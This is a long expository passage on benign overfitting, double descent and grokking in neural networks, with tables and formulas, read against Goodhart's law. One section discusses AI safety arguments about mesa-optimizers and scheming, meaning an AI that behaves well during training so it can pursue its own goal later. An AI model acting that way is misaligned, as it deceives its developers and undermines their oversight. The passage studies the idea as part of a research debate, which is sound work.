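Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, consider it more realistic to hold the task fixed while the data grows without limit. They call a learning method benign if its test error approaches the lowest achievable, tempered if the error settles at a higher but finite level, and catastrophic if it grows without bound. In classification, where error cannot exceed 100%, catastrophic means no better than random guessing.

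They derive conditions for kernel regression, which predicts y for a new input from the training answers, using a chosen function (the kernel) to measure how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression is equivalent to linear regression on a very large, often infinite, set of features, so it too has a list of variances λ₁, λ₂, and so on:

| Class | Test error with unlimited data | Condition on the kernel | Examples |
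|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | s² | Variances fall barely fast enough to have a finite sum, or there is a ridge penalty | Any kernel with a fixed ridge penalty |
| Tempered | αs² | Variances fall as i^(−α), with α > 1, and no penalty | Laplace kernel |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | Variances fall at least as fast as i^(−log i), and no penalty | Gaussian kernel |

The effective ranks explain why a power law is tempered. If the variances fall as i^(−α), then r_k is roughly k/(α − 1), so it reaches a multiple of n only when k is itself a multiple of n, and k/n doesn't shrink as n grows. For the Laplace kernel, whose similarity measure falls exponentially with distance, α is (d + 1)/d for data of dimension d. The formula then implies that noise adds s²/d to the lowest achievable error, which is 10% of s² in ten dimensions and 1% in a hundred. These results rest on approximations from statistical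 physics that lack a full proof, but simulations with power-law variances produced errors close to αs².

*Deep learning* compares the Laplace fit in one dimension to a rope hanging from nails, one at each data point. The rope's shape between two neighbouring nails depends only on their heights, so if noise has moved either nail, the whole stretch between them is wrong. More data brings the nails closer together, but each stretch still hangs from two noisy nails. Changing the kernel's width does not fix this.

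Ordinary neural networks trained to fit noisy labels exactly fall into the tempered class. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image classifier to tell animals from vehicles after randomly flipping a fraction of the training labels. As the training set grew, the test error levelled off well above zero, at a level that rose with the fraction flipped. Across their classification experiments, each extra percentage point of flipped labels eventually added about one point of test error, which is as bad as copying the label of the most similar training example. Even on an artificial task where the right answer was always the same, a small network that fitted a few wrong labels failed to learn it.

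The same networks came close to benign when the researchers stopped training early. In one run, a small network was trained to learn a constant from noisy measurements. Training and test error fell together until training error reached the noise level. After that, any further reduction in training error came from fitting noise, and test error rose before settling at a finite level. Mallinar and colleagues caution that all their datasets were of moderate size.

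How surprising this is depends on the definition of benign overfitting. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* uses the term more loosely, for a model that can fit pure noise yet still predicts well on structured data. Its example is a polynomial of order 150 with heavier penalties on higher powers, which fits simple data with a simple curve and random data exactly. It also finds that accuracy on a standard set of small photographs falls steadily as more labels are altered, which agrees with the tempered result. Networks do well in practice partly because most of their training labels are right. If 1% are wrong, a tempered fit lowers accuracy by roughly one percentage point.

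### Newer results on optimizers, networks and transformers

Bartlett and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply directly to deep networks. Even in very wide networks that a linear model describes closely, the features violate the theorem's assumption of independent components. Later theory has covered networks more directly, though often under conditions that favour a benign result. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) observes that almost all work on benign overfitting in networks concerns data with far more dimensions than data points, and argues that a fixed dimension is often more realistic.

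*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) avoids that restriction. It proves that overfitting is tempered both for the smallest network that fits a noisy dataset exactly and for a typical network drawn at random from all the larger ones that do. The first result is a warning against a simple appeal to Occam's razor, because the noise causes lasting error even in the smallest network that fits it.

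Benign fits exist in a fixed dimension. With only a few dimensions, the function has to return to the true pattern immediately after each noisy point, so it must be smooth almost everywhere, with a very narrow spike at every training example. *Mind the spikes* (2023) builds this shape into a network by using units that combine a smooth response with a spiky one, so the fitted function splits into a signal component and a spike component. It is still unknown under what conditions such networks learn the right signal.

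Whether overfitting is benign also depends on the training method. Plain gradient descent tends towards weights with a small sum of squares, while other optimizers tend towards weights that are small by other measures. In some settings Adam, the usual choice for large networks, ends at the exact fit whose largest single weight is as small as possible. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, prove that overfitting can be benign for this measure and many others, but under different conditions on the data. The worked example meets their condition for the sum of squares and fails it by a wide margin for the largest weight. When only the largest weight counts, a million small weights measure no more than one, so the tail can fit the signal without increasing the measure. If signal and noise both have variance 1 and the ten large directions share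 the signal equally, the true weights are about 0.32 each, but the fit would keep every weight below about 0.02 and lose nearly all the signal while still matching every data point.

Barzilai and Shamir also find that whether overfitting is benign depends on more than the variances. Earlier work had found benign overfitting with normally distributed inputs when the weights are measured by the sum of their absolute values. But Barzilai and Shamir show that if each feature takes one of two opposite values at random, the excess error under this measure can grow with the logarithm of the number of data points.

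Transformers, the networks behind language models, can overfit benignly or harmfully. Their attention mechanism weights the parts of the input by relevance. In *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025), attention moved quickly to the informative parts of the input when overfitting was benign, and gradually to the noise when it was harmful. Final test loss rose with the share of flipped labels.

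*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) tests models that receive labelled examples in their input and must label one more, called the query. When only the example labels were noisy, the models showed some form of benign overfitting in nearly every configuration. When the query labels were noisy too, a higher dimension could make the models fail unless the signal grew with it. A higher dimension helps make fitted noise less harmful in linear regression, but this intuition does not carry over reliably to these models.

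### Where language models keep memorized errors

Several studies have looked inside trained models for a similar division between signal and tail. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on four-digit addition and on two-step questions about relations, with some wrong answers in the training data. The models still computed the correct intermediate results even when they gave a memorized wrong answer, and disrupting that reasoning also damaged the memorization. In the addition task, the models stored the errors through slight shifts in neurons that already took part in the calculation, rather than in a separate lookup table. This resembles the linear case, where the memorized noise is added to a nearly correct fit.

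But a correct rule inside the model is of little use if the need to fit wrong labels suppresses it. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this in models trained on arithmetic with about 80% wrong labels, which still recovered the rule internally. The study's tools could not fully separate the neurons that held the rule from those that held the errors.

The separation is incomplete in larger models too. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that they could distinguish memorization by curvature, which describes how sharply a model's error changes as its weights move in a given direction. Removing the components linked to memorization consistently harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts from training, but left intact logical reasoning and the ability to find facts in a supplied text.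 In the worked example, discarding the tail would do no harm because it contains nothing useful, but in a language model the directions that hold memorized examples also seem to hold abilities the developer wants to keep.

### What remains of Goodhart's law

Benign overfitting is consistent with the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the worked example, least squares on the ten large directions has a training error of 0.99s² and a test error of 1.01s², a gap of 0.02s². The exact fit lowers training error, the proxy, to zero without improving test error, the true objective, which stays almost the same. The gap therefore grows about fiftyfold, almost entirely because the proxy improved.

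The finding weakens the strong form of the claim. The true objective does get worse here, but only by 0.001s². With a tempered method the harm is larger but bounded, and only a catastrophic method fits the warning that hard optimization can leave us worse off than doing nothing.

Optimization also did not remove the errors in the proxy. The model still returns the exact noisy values on its training inputs. These errors do little harm because new inputs rarely point in the directions where the model stores them. This is true only for inputs from the training distribution, and shifted or deliberately chosen inputs can make the errors reappear in its predictions.

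The result also depends on the covariance of the inputs. The signal has to lie in a few high-variance directions. The remaining low-variance directions have to be numerous enough to dilute the noise, but their total variance has to be too small to absorb the signal. An engineer can add low-variance directions by enlarging the model, but the task determines which directions carry the signal.

The most important assumption for Goodhart arguments is that the noise is independent of the inputs. Suppose the labelers make a consistent mistake, so every recorded y is too high by half the value of the first large direction. This error has a variance of 0.25, a quarter of the variance of random noise with s² = 1. But the model learns it as part of the pattern, and it adds about 0.25 to the test error, over twenty times as much as the random noise does. Adding more small directions or more data would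 not help, because nothing in the training set distinguishes the mistake from the truth.

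## Image classifiers that improve as they grow past a perfect fit

No exact formula gives the test error of a large neural network, so most of what researchers know about networks that fit their training data perfectly comes from experiments. Many of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 of the photographs and test on the other 10,000, where random guessing is right 10% of the time.

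### Networks that can memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard image networks on the result. Nothing in the photographs predicted these labels, so a network could fit them only by memorizing them. The networks did so with the same settings as for the real labels, and training took at most a few times longer. They also fitted images of random noise. On ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a network reached 95% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

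These are the CIFAR-10 results for a network with about 1.65 million parameters, or 33 for each training image:

| Training labels | Safeguards against overfitting | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Random cropping and weight decay | 100% | 89.1% |
| Real | None | 100% | 85.8% |
| Random | None | 100% | 9.8% |

With random cropping, the network trains on shifted copies of each photograph. Weight decay penalizes large weights, much as ridge regression does. Both help a little, but the network predicts well without them.

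Training drove the proxy to its maximum in all three rows, but the gap between proxy and goal is 14 points in the second row and 90 in the third. Both rows use the same network and training method, so the harm done by the fit also depends on the data and can't be determined from the ability to memorize or a perfect training score alone.

Classical learning theory had trouble explaining this. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the theory gives an upper bound on the gap between training and test error that holds for every function in a class at once. If the networks in a class can fit any labels, the bound is as large as the gap can possibly be. It is correct but useless, because it is the same for real labels as for random ones.

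A perfect fit doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Zhang and colleagues also trained a fully connected network, whose structure ignores which pixels are next to each other. It had slightly more parameters and fitted every real label, but its test accuracy was only 52%.

Longer training sometimes reduced accuracy. On ImageNet without regularization, test accuracy peaked at 63.2% during training and ended at 59.8%. With weight decay alone, it peaked at 72.6% and ended at 67.2%. These drops of three to five points are a strong Goodhart effect, though slightly overstated because the researchers used the test images to find the peaks. The drops are small for a task where guessing scores 0.1%, and on CIFAR-10 the researchers saw no benefit from stopping early.

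### Deep double descent

Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, but not what happens as networks grow from small to large. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) tested this experimentally. The experiments are now several years old, and their networks were small by current standards. The main example is ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers. The researchers made narrower versions of it by lowering k, the number that sets how many pattern detectors each layer has, from its standard value of 64.

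"Deep Double Descent" reports test error for ResNet18 networks of different widths, each trained for 4,000 epochs (full passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels on 15% of the training images. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak where the networks could only just fit the training set, and then fell again. The standard ResNet18 was the widest network tested and lay beyond the peak.

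The researchers also moved the peak towards larger networks by adding label noise, training images or random cropping, each of which makes a perfect fit harder. These shifts give better evidence than a single curve would that the peak depends on the ability to fit the data, not on a particular network size. They suggest that the peak has the same cause as in linear regression.

Test error followed a similar pattern over training time. With 20% label noise, the smallest networks improved throughout training. In medium-sized networks, which could barely reach zero training error by the end, test error fell and then rose in the classical U shape, so stopping early was best. In large networks, test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again. In some runs with 10% label noise, the final error was lower than the earlier minimum, so stopping when the error first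 rose would have produced a worse network.

The training-time result is the most direct challenge to the claim that harder optimization hurts. The network and the data stayed fixed while optimization of the proxy continued, and performance on the goal got worse for a while and then recovered.

More training data could also make a model worse. The researchers trained transformers of various sizes to translate between German and English, on either 4,000 or 18,000 sentence pairs. The larger dataset usually gave better translations, but fitting it took a larger model, so the peak in test error moved to larger models. As a result, some medium-sized models did worse with 18,000 pairs than with 4,000.

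To bring these results together, Nakkiran and colleagues defined a quantity called effective model complexity. It belongs to a training procedure T, which includes the network, the optimizer and the number of steps, and it is the largest number of examples that T can fit almost perfectly:

$$
\text{EMC}(T) = \max\{\,n : \text{average training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ examples} \le \varepsilon\,\}
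$$

"Deep Double Descent" defines the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of training examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε, which the paper sets to 0.1. The paper's hypothesis is that when effective complexity is far below or far above the size of the actual training set, any change that raises it will lower test error. When the two are close, such a change may help or hurt. For linear regression on random features, effective complexity is the number of features, p, so the peak in test error when p equals the number of training examples, n, is a special case. Longer training raises effective complexity, and label noise lowers it because noisy labels are harder to fit. Classical measures of capacity ignore both training time and labels, so they can't locate the peak.

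"Deep Double Descent" acknowledges that its hypothesis is loose, with no principled way to choose ε and no definition of "far" from the threshold. Any unexpected rise in the curve can therefore be explained as lying close to the threshold. The hypothesis also can't hold for every training procedure. A program that stores each example in a lookup table and guesses on everything else can fit any number of examples but predicts new ones no better than chance. The hypothesis describes networks as people usually train them, and does not imply that a greater ability to fit data is good in itself.

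### Whether the peak matters

People often confuse the claim that test error has a second descent with the claim that bigger models do not overfit badly. Only the claim about overfitting conflicts with the Goodhart intuition, which implies that a large network trained to zero training error will do poorly on new data. The good accuracy of such networks contradicts this whether or not smaller networks went through a peak in test error. If test error simply fell with size, the contradiction would be even clearer. Most objections to double descent concern the peak.

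One objection is that the peak depends on label noise. These are the conditions under which Nakkiran and colleagues found it:

| Task | Added label noise | Peak as the model grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | Usually only a plateau | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | None | Yes | No |

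OpenAI, where one of the researchers worked, states in its summary that the peak is "smaller and easy to miss" without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that noise only stands in for difficulty, and that the curve would look the same if the labels had been changed by a fixed rule too complicated for the networks to learn. That is plausible for model size, where peaks did appear without added noise, but the table has no such case for training time. The evidence that longer training can repair overfitting therefore comes entirely from datasets to which the researchers had added noise.

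Whether a peak appears can also depend on the measure of error. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reproduced the ResNet18 curve, but on CIFAR-100 it found a peak only in test loss, not in the share of wrong answers. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If two networks misclassify the same image, one that gave the correct class 10% has a loss of 2.3, and one that gave it 0.1% has a loss of 6.9. Test loss can therefore peak near the threshold because the network becomes overconfident in its wrong answers, even if it doesn't make more of them.

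Another objection is that early stopping usually removes the peak, and engineers normally stop early or use some other safeguard. Nakkiran and colleagues agree and say this fits their hypothesis, because a network whose training stops early never reaches a perfect fit. They also found an exception in ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 without added noise, which still showed a peak as model size increased, even with the best possible stopping time. In another experiment, the peak remained with weight decay. The objection makes the peak less important in practice, but it also partly supports the Goodhart intuition, because if stopping early removes the peak, further fitting did harm near the threshold.

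Some earlier curves owe part of their shape to the training procedure. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed this work in a newsletter, pointed out that Belkin and colleagues started each neural network below the threshold from the trained weights of the next smaller one, but started those above it from scratch. When all of them started from scratch, by Shah's reading of the charts, accuracy at the threshold was about 85% instead of 80%, and the remaining peak was small enough to be noise.

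The curves for decision trees had a different problem, because the models grew in two ways. A decision tree classifies a case by applying a series of tests, and each possible end point is a leaf. Belkin and colleagues increased the number of leaves until one tree fitted the data perfectly, then increased the number of trees and averaged their predictions. Averaging was already well known to reduce error, so the second fall in error doesn't show that ever larger trees get better.

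Alicia Curth and colleagues developed this objection systematically for trees, boosting and linear regression in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. They argue that in each case, error begins its second fall when the horizontal axis switches to another way of adding complexity. When they plotted error against the effective number of parameters used for new inputs, the curves became U-shaped again. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) similarly reports that bigger neural networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions for unseen inputs.

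The objection that the procedure changed mostly doesn't apply to the experiments in *Deep Double Descent*, because the networks below and above the threshold differed only in width. Shah wrote that these results convinced him the phenomenon was real. The experiments did not vary depth, so they are evidence only about wider networks. Curth and colleagues' argument is also compatible with large models predicting better. It keeps the U-shaped curve by counting those models as less complex, so anyone who uses the curve to warn against large models first has to show that they are complex in the relevant sense.

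The loss of large language models usually falls smoothly as they grow, with no peak, probably because developers train them on more text than they can fit exactly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* notes that large language models are in many cases not overparameterized. The translation models that showed a peak were trained on far smaller datasets, with many passes over the data. The smooth curves are therefore compatible with double descent, but they provide little evidence about what happens after a perfect fit.

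### Why one perfect fit predicts better than another

Near the threshold, much of the error comes from relying on a single network. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five networks at each width, combined their predictions by vote, and found that this helped most around the peak. Voting cancels many of the mistakes that differ between networks, and those mistakes reflect variance rather than something all the networks failed to learn.

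Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, develop this idea with tools from the theory of data compression, where assigning high probability to what happens is equivalent to describing it in few bits. They bound the excess test loss of a trained network by a sum of four terms:

$$
\text{excess loss} \le \text{misfit} + \text{regret} + \text{prior cost} + \text{single-fit gap}
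$$

Misfit compares the network's loss on the real data with its loss on data from the closest function the network can represent. Regret is the extra loss that even the best predictor incurs because the function that generated the data is unknown. The prior cost is the further loss from starting with a particular set of assumptions about which functions are likely. The single-fit gap is the extra loss from using one best-fitting network instead of an average over all plausible ones. Regret cannot fall as the model class grows, so a second fall in the bound has to come from the other terms.

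To isolate the single-fit gap, Cheng and Spiegel trained networks on random CIFAR-10 labels. The misfit is then zero, because a network can represent the correct answer, a 10% probability for every class, which has a loss of 2.303. Near the threshold, at k = 14, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659. They also averaged over networks drawn by a noisy version of gradient descent, which moves among plausible weights without settling on one set. That average had a loss of 2.303.

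The noisy method doesn't have to fit the training labels exactly, so the comparison changes two things at once. Another experiment partly separates the effects by averaging ordinary networks. With 20% label noise, averaging 32 networks removed the peak in the error rate. With fully random labels, averaging 16 only reduced the peak in the loss. The single-fit gap therefore seems to be a large part of the peak, though Cheng and Spiegel do not claim it is always the largest. They did not measure the other terms on real labels, and their bound may be far above the actual loss.

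Averaging explains how to remove the peak, but practitioners generally use one large network, and that works too. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* looks for the reason in the effective dimensionality of a trained network:

$$
N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}
$$

Each λᵢ measures how sharply the training loss curves when the weights move in one direction, and α is a constant. A sharply curved direction adds almost 1 to the sum and a flat one almost 0, so the sum roughly counts the directions that the data determine. The sum rose and fell with the test loss of the ResNet18 networks. Past the threshold, the data determined fewer directions as the networks gained parameters.

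*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* treats these observations as examples of soft inductive biases. A soft bias allows any function but prefers some to others that fit equally well, whereas a hard bias rules functions out, as when a modeller allows only straight lines. According to the paper, larger networks prefer simple functions more strongly because flat regions take up a larger share of the possible weights as networks grow, so training finds them more easily. The paper calls the full explanation an open question.

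Size helps only if training's preference among perfect fits suits the task. In a 2019 blog post also titled *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran and his co-authors fit a polynomial of degree 1,000 to a few points, and it passes through all of them while staying close to the true curve. They build it from Legendre polynomials. With plain powers of x instead, fits of very high degree seem to lose their advantage, because keeping the weights small then favours different curves.

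A theorem much older than these experiments connects preferences to test error. Before seeing the data, give every function h a weight P(h), with weights that sum to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

$$
\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}
$$

The size of the class does not appear, only the weight of the function that training finds. If we give more weight to functions with shorter descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the number of bits in the compressed network. The result for 50,000 training images, zero training error and 95% confidence depends on how much the network has to store:

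| What the network stores | Bits | Largest error the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
| A compact rule for real labels | 16,000 | 33% |
| The changes to 15% of the labels, with the rule itself free | 54,000 | 61% |
| 50,000 random labels | 166,000 | No limit |

The first row is an illustrative size, and the other two give the least storage that the labels require. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites an actual bound of 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. So the theorem distinguishes real labels from random ones, which the classical limit could not.

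The theorem is much less informative about networks that fit noise. It applies the full penalty for every memorized label, even if memorizing a wrong label barely affects predictions on other inputs, as in the linear example of benign overfitting.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are more sceptical of explanations based on simplicity. They argue that classical theorems connect good predictions to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, while the newer accounts rely on properties of individual functions, such as small weights or short descriptions. No comparable theorem, they say, supports the newer accounts. In their view, calling these properties "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

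The theorem above doesn't refute them, because it would hold just as well if we gave the highest weights to absurdly complicated functions. It gives a better guarantee when the data match preferences fixed in advance, but it doesn't establish that short descriptions are the right preference. For that, we must also assume that real images have patterns with short descriptions, which is well supported. There is weaker support for preferring solutions with small weights. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of handwritten digits before fitting them exactly, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved. Norms computed from different features are not strictly comparable, but this result shows that a smaller norm does not by itself identify the better predictor.

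### What AI safety writers inferred

In 2019, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger used double descent to argue that, among networks with zero training error, larger ones predict better because they better match the built-in biases of training. The training data can't explain the difference, he reasoned, because all of these networks fit it equally well. If the biases roughly amount to a preference for simplicity, he concluded, larger networks that fit perfectly are simpler than smaller ones that do.

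This worried him because of what he calls mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves search for ways to reach some goal, possibly not the one their developers intended. A general search procedure can be a compact way to produce many different behaviours, so a stronger preference for simplicity might make such networks more likely. He also rejected the idea that built-in preferences stop mattering as models grow, because past the threshold they account for all further improvement.

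Shah accepted that double descent happens in some settings but doubted that it happens in most realistic ones, so he was reluctant to base surprising conclusions on it. He also asked why a preference for simplicity that operates throughout training would fail to help at the threshold. Hubinger answered that the preference acts mainly as a tie-breaker, so it has little effect when only one function fits. Linear regression supports Hubinger on this point, as long as training uses no ridge penalty.

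Shah found the explanation less convincing when applied to training time, because gradient descent would have to memorize the noise in a harmful way and then rearrange the same network to memorize it harmlessly. Hubinger replied that more functions become reachable as training continues, so the preference applies to a larger set. Shah's broader objection was that powerful AI systems will probably have too much data to fit exactly, in which case facts about perfect fits may not apply to them.

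Later measurements support a limited version of Hubinger's claim. Larger networks can have lower effective dimensionality and compress to smaller files. But these are different kinds of simplicity, and smoothness is another. A function that jumps between 0 and 1 at every whole number can be described in one line but is not smooth. The argument about mesa-optimizers depends on a preference for short descriptions, and evidence that large networks favour smooth or flat solutions does not establish that preference.

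Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope used the same evidence for the opposite purpose in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They disputed an argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. According to that argument, the goals that would lead a system to scheme far outnumber the ones developers want, so training will probably produce a schemer.

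Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit. There are 10^10,000 ways to label the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and fewer than one in 10^6,000 of them gets 85% right. Functions that fit the training data can produce any of these labellings, so someone who simply counted them would expect a trained network to do badly on the test images. But Zhang and colleagues' network got 86% right without any safeguards against overfitting.

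Hubinger objected that they should have counted weights or programs instead of functions. Training chooses weights, and many more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so if we count this way, we should expect good generalization. A counting argument about scheming has to use the same method. Experiments cited in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* give this way of counting some support. Researchers drew weights at random until a network happened to fit the training data, and such networks could predict about as well as ones trained by gradient descent.

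Belrose and Pope's example therefore refutes arguments that count functions without considering how training selects them. It doesn't show whether schemers are common among the weights that training is likely to find. The success of image classifiers can't show that either, because a schemer would also answer ordinary test questions correctly.

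## Networks and language models trained long after the data is fitted

In supervised learning, the closest equivalent to "optimizing harder" is training the same network for longer on the same data. In *Deep Double Descent*, test error fell a second time as training continued, but only on datasets with added label noise. Test performance recovers far more when networks are trained on small arithmetic tables that contain no wrong answers.

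### Grokking

In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, as hours do on a clock. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on a random part of the table of all such equations and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

For division, Power and colleagues trained on half the table, about 4,700 equations. Training accuracy was almost perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out equations stayed near chance, about 1%, for the first 100,000 steps. It then rose to almost 100% near the millionth step. They named this late generalization grokking.

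The loss on held-out equations in this run started rising after about 100 steps and kept rising until about step 100,000. Early stopping would have ended training before the network did any better than guessing.

Grokking is most pronounced when the training set is barely large enough. In a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose at almost the same time. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalize within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table. A perfect training score therefore does not show whether training longer will help.

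### The algorithm inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113 for some whole number k, and adds the angles of the two inputs. It then scores every candidate answer c by

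$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

This is largest, at 1, when c is the correct sum. A single value of k barely distinguishes the correct sum, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because the five waves all peak together only at the correct sum. When the researchers deleted everything in the output except these five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been adding error.

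Knowing the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it before it affected test accuracy. One of their measures deletes the five frequencies and checks how much worse the network then does on its training data. If the network has only memorized, the deletion costs little. They divided training into three phases:

| Training passes | Phase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | Training loss fell; the five frequencies played no part |
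| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Training answers came to depend on the five frequencies; test loss stayed flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | The memorized component shrank and test loss dropped suddenly |

So the network had been improving for thousands of passes before any ordinary measure showed it. Nanda and colleagues attribute the improvement to weight decay, the penalty on large weights. The rotation algorithm fits the training data with smaller weights than memorization does, so once the loss was near zero, the penalty favoured replacing memorization with the algorithm. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization.

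### Weight decay after the work of 2025 and 2026

Many accounts of grokking treat weight decay as its cause. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) states that weight decay "proved essential" in the original experiments. This is wrong about the best-known one, a million-step run that used no weight decay, according to an appendix to Power and colleagues' paper. In their other runs, though, weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions.

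Liu, Michaud and Tegmark gave an influential version of the weight-decay account in *Omnigrok* (2022). They plotted loss against the overall size of the weights. Training loss was L-shaped, close to zero for all but small weights, while test loss was U-shaped, lowest at an intermediate size. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data quickly but generalize only later, once weight decay has shrunk the weights to the size where test loss is low. They used this idea to induce grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and to remove it on arithmetic tasks.

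Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, showed that the weights do not have to shrink. They asked why networks without weight decay often get stuck, and found that part of the answer is rounding. Networks that classify usually train on a loss that depends on the lead m of the correct answer's score over its rivals. With one rival it is

$$\text{loss} = \ln(1+e^{-m})$$

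If the correct answer scores 5 points higher than the only alternative, the loss is 0.0067. Doubling every score raises this lead to 10 and reduces the loss to 0.000045 without changing any prediction. Once a network has fitted its data, multiplying all the scores is the easiest way to reduce the loss, and Prieto and colleagues found that updates pointed largely in this direction. At a lead of about 17, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the loss to exactly zero, and learning from that example almost stops.

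They tested the explanation with two interventions. Replacing the exponential in the loss with a function that grows more slowly prevented the rounding error, and networks grokked without any weight decay, even as their weights grew substantially. A modified optimizer that removes the part of each update that merely rescales the weights eliminated the delay, and one network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. So weight decay often works by limiting how much training lowers the loss merely by scaling up the weights, and other methods can do the same.

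The format of the data also affects whether test accuracy lags behind training accuracy. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead of its own separate input, memorization became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, induced grokking by adding inputs that carried spurious information. They also found grokking in linear regression, so it does not require a neural network.

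*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail the runs that do use weight decay. Their two-layer network adds modulo 23. After memorization, its weights kept growing for a while, as reducing the loss strengthened one dominant frequency in each neuron and weight decay pruned the others. Weight decay dominated only after about 10,000 steps. In Nanda and colleagues' network, by contrast, the weights were already shrinking while the algorithm formed. He and colleagues also note that a held-out pair is not a real test if the training set contains the same pair in reverse order, since a + b equals b + a. With their split, that applies to about seven in ten held-out pairs.

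No explanation of grokking covers every case. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reviews competing explanations, including a late switch to learning features and a move to flatter regions of the loss landscape, and concludes that nobody has yet unified them.

### What is left to optimize after a perfect fit

If training accuracy is already 100%, it cannot explain any further change in the network. The loss can, because it stays above zero. In many networks without constant terms, multiplying all the weights by a number c multiplies the output scores by c^L, where L is the number of layers. If ρ is the size of the weights and u their direction, the loss on well-fitted data is then roughly

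$$\text{loss} \approx \sum_i e^{-\rho^{L} m_i(u)}$$

where mᵢ(u) is the lead on example i when the weights have size 1. Training can reduce this sum by increasing ρ, which changes no predictions, or by changing u. When ρ is large, the example with the smallest lead contributes almost all of the loss, so a useful change in u is one that increases that smallest lead. Its value is called the margin. As Prieto and colleagues recount, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved in 2020 that gradient descent on such networks goes on increasing the margin after every training example is right. Rounding can end this process early.

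With weight decay, training minimizes the loss plus a multiple of the squared weight norm, ρ². The network can therefore move from one perfect fit to another with smaller weights. Training accuracy would be the same for both.

A model simple enough to solve shows how much depends on the remaining loss. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, consider labels of +1 or −1 and a core feature that always equals the label times a small number ε. There are also d nuisance features of ordinary size, which are pure noise. The model multiplies two weights together to form its coefficient on the core feature, so this coefficient grows slowly at first. Let θ be the core feature's contribution to the prediction, with 1 the ideal, and let λ be the weight decay. After the nuisance weights have settled, θ changes at the rate

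$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\theta\,\big[\varepsilon q(1-\theta) - \lambda\big]$$

Here q is the share of the variation in the training labels that the nuisance features cannot reproduce. One experiment has 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, so q is about 0.1. The nuisance features alone are enough to classify about 99.9% of the training examples correctly, although they are useless for predicting new ones. But a tenth of the squared error remains, and only the core feature can remove it. With ε = 0.01, removing it takes a long time, and test accuracy stays low meanwhile.

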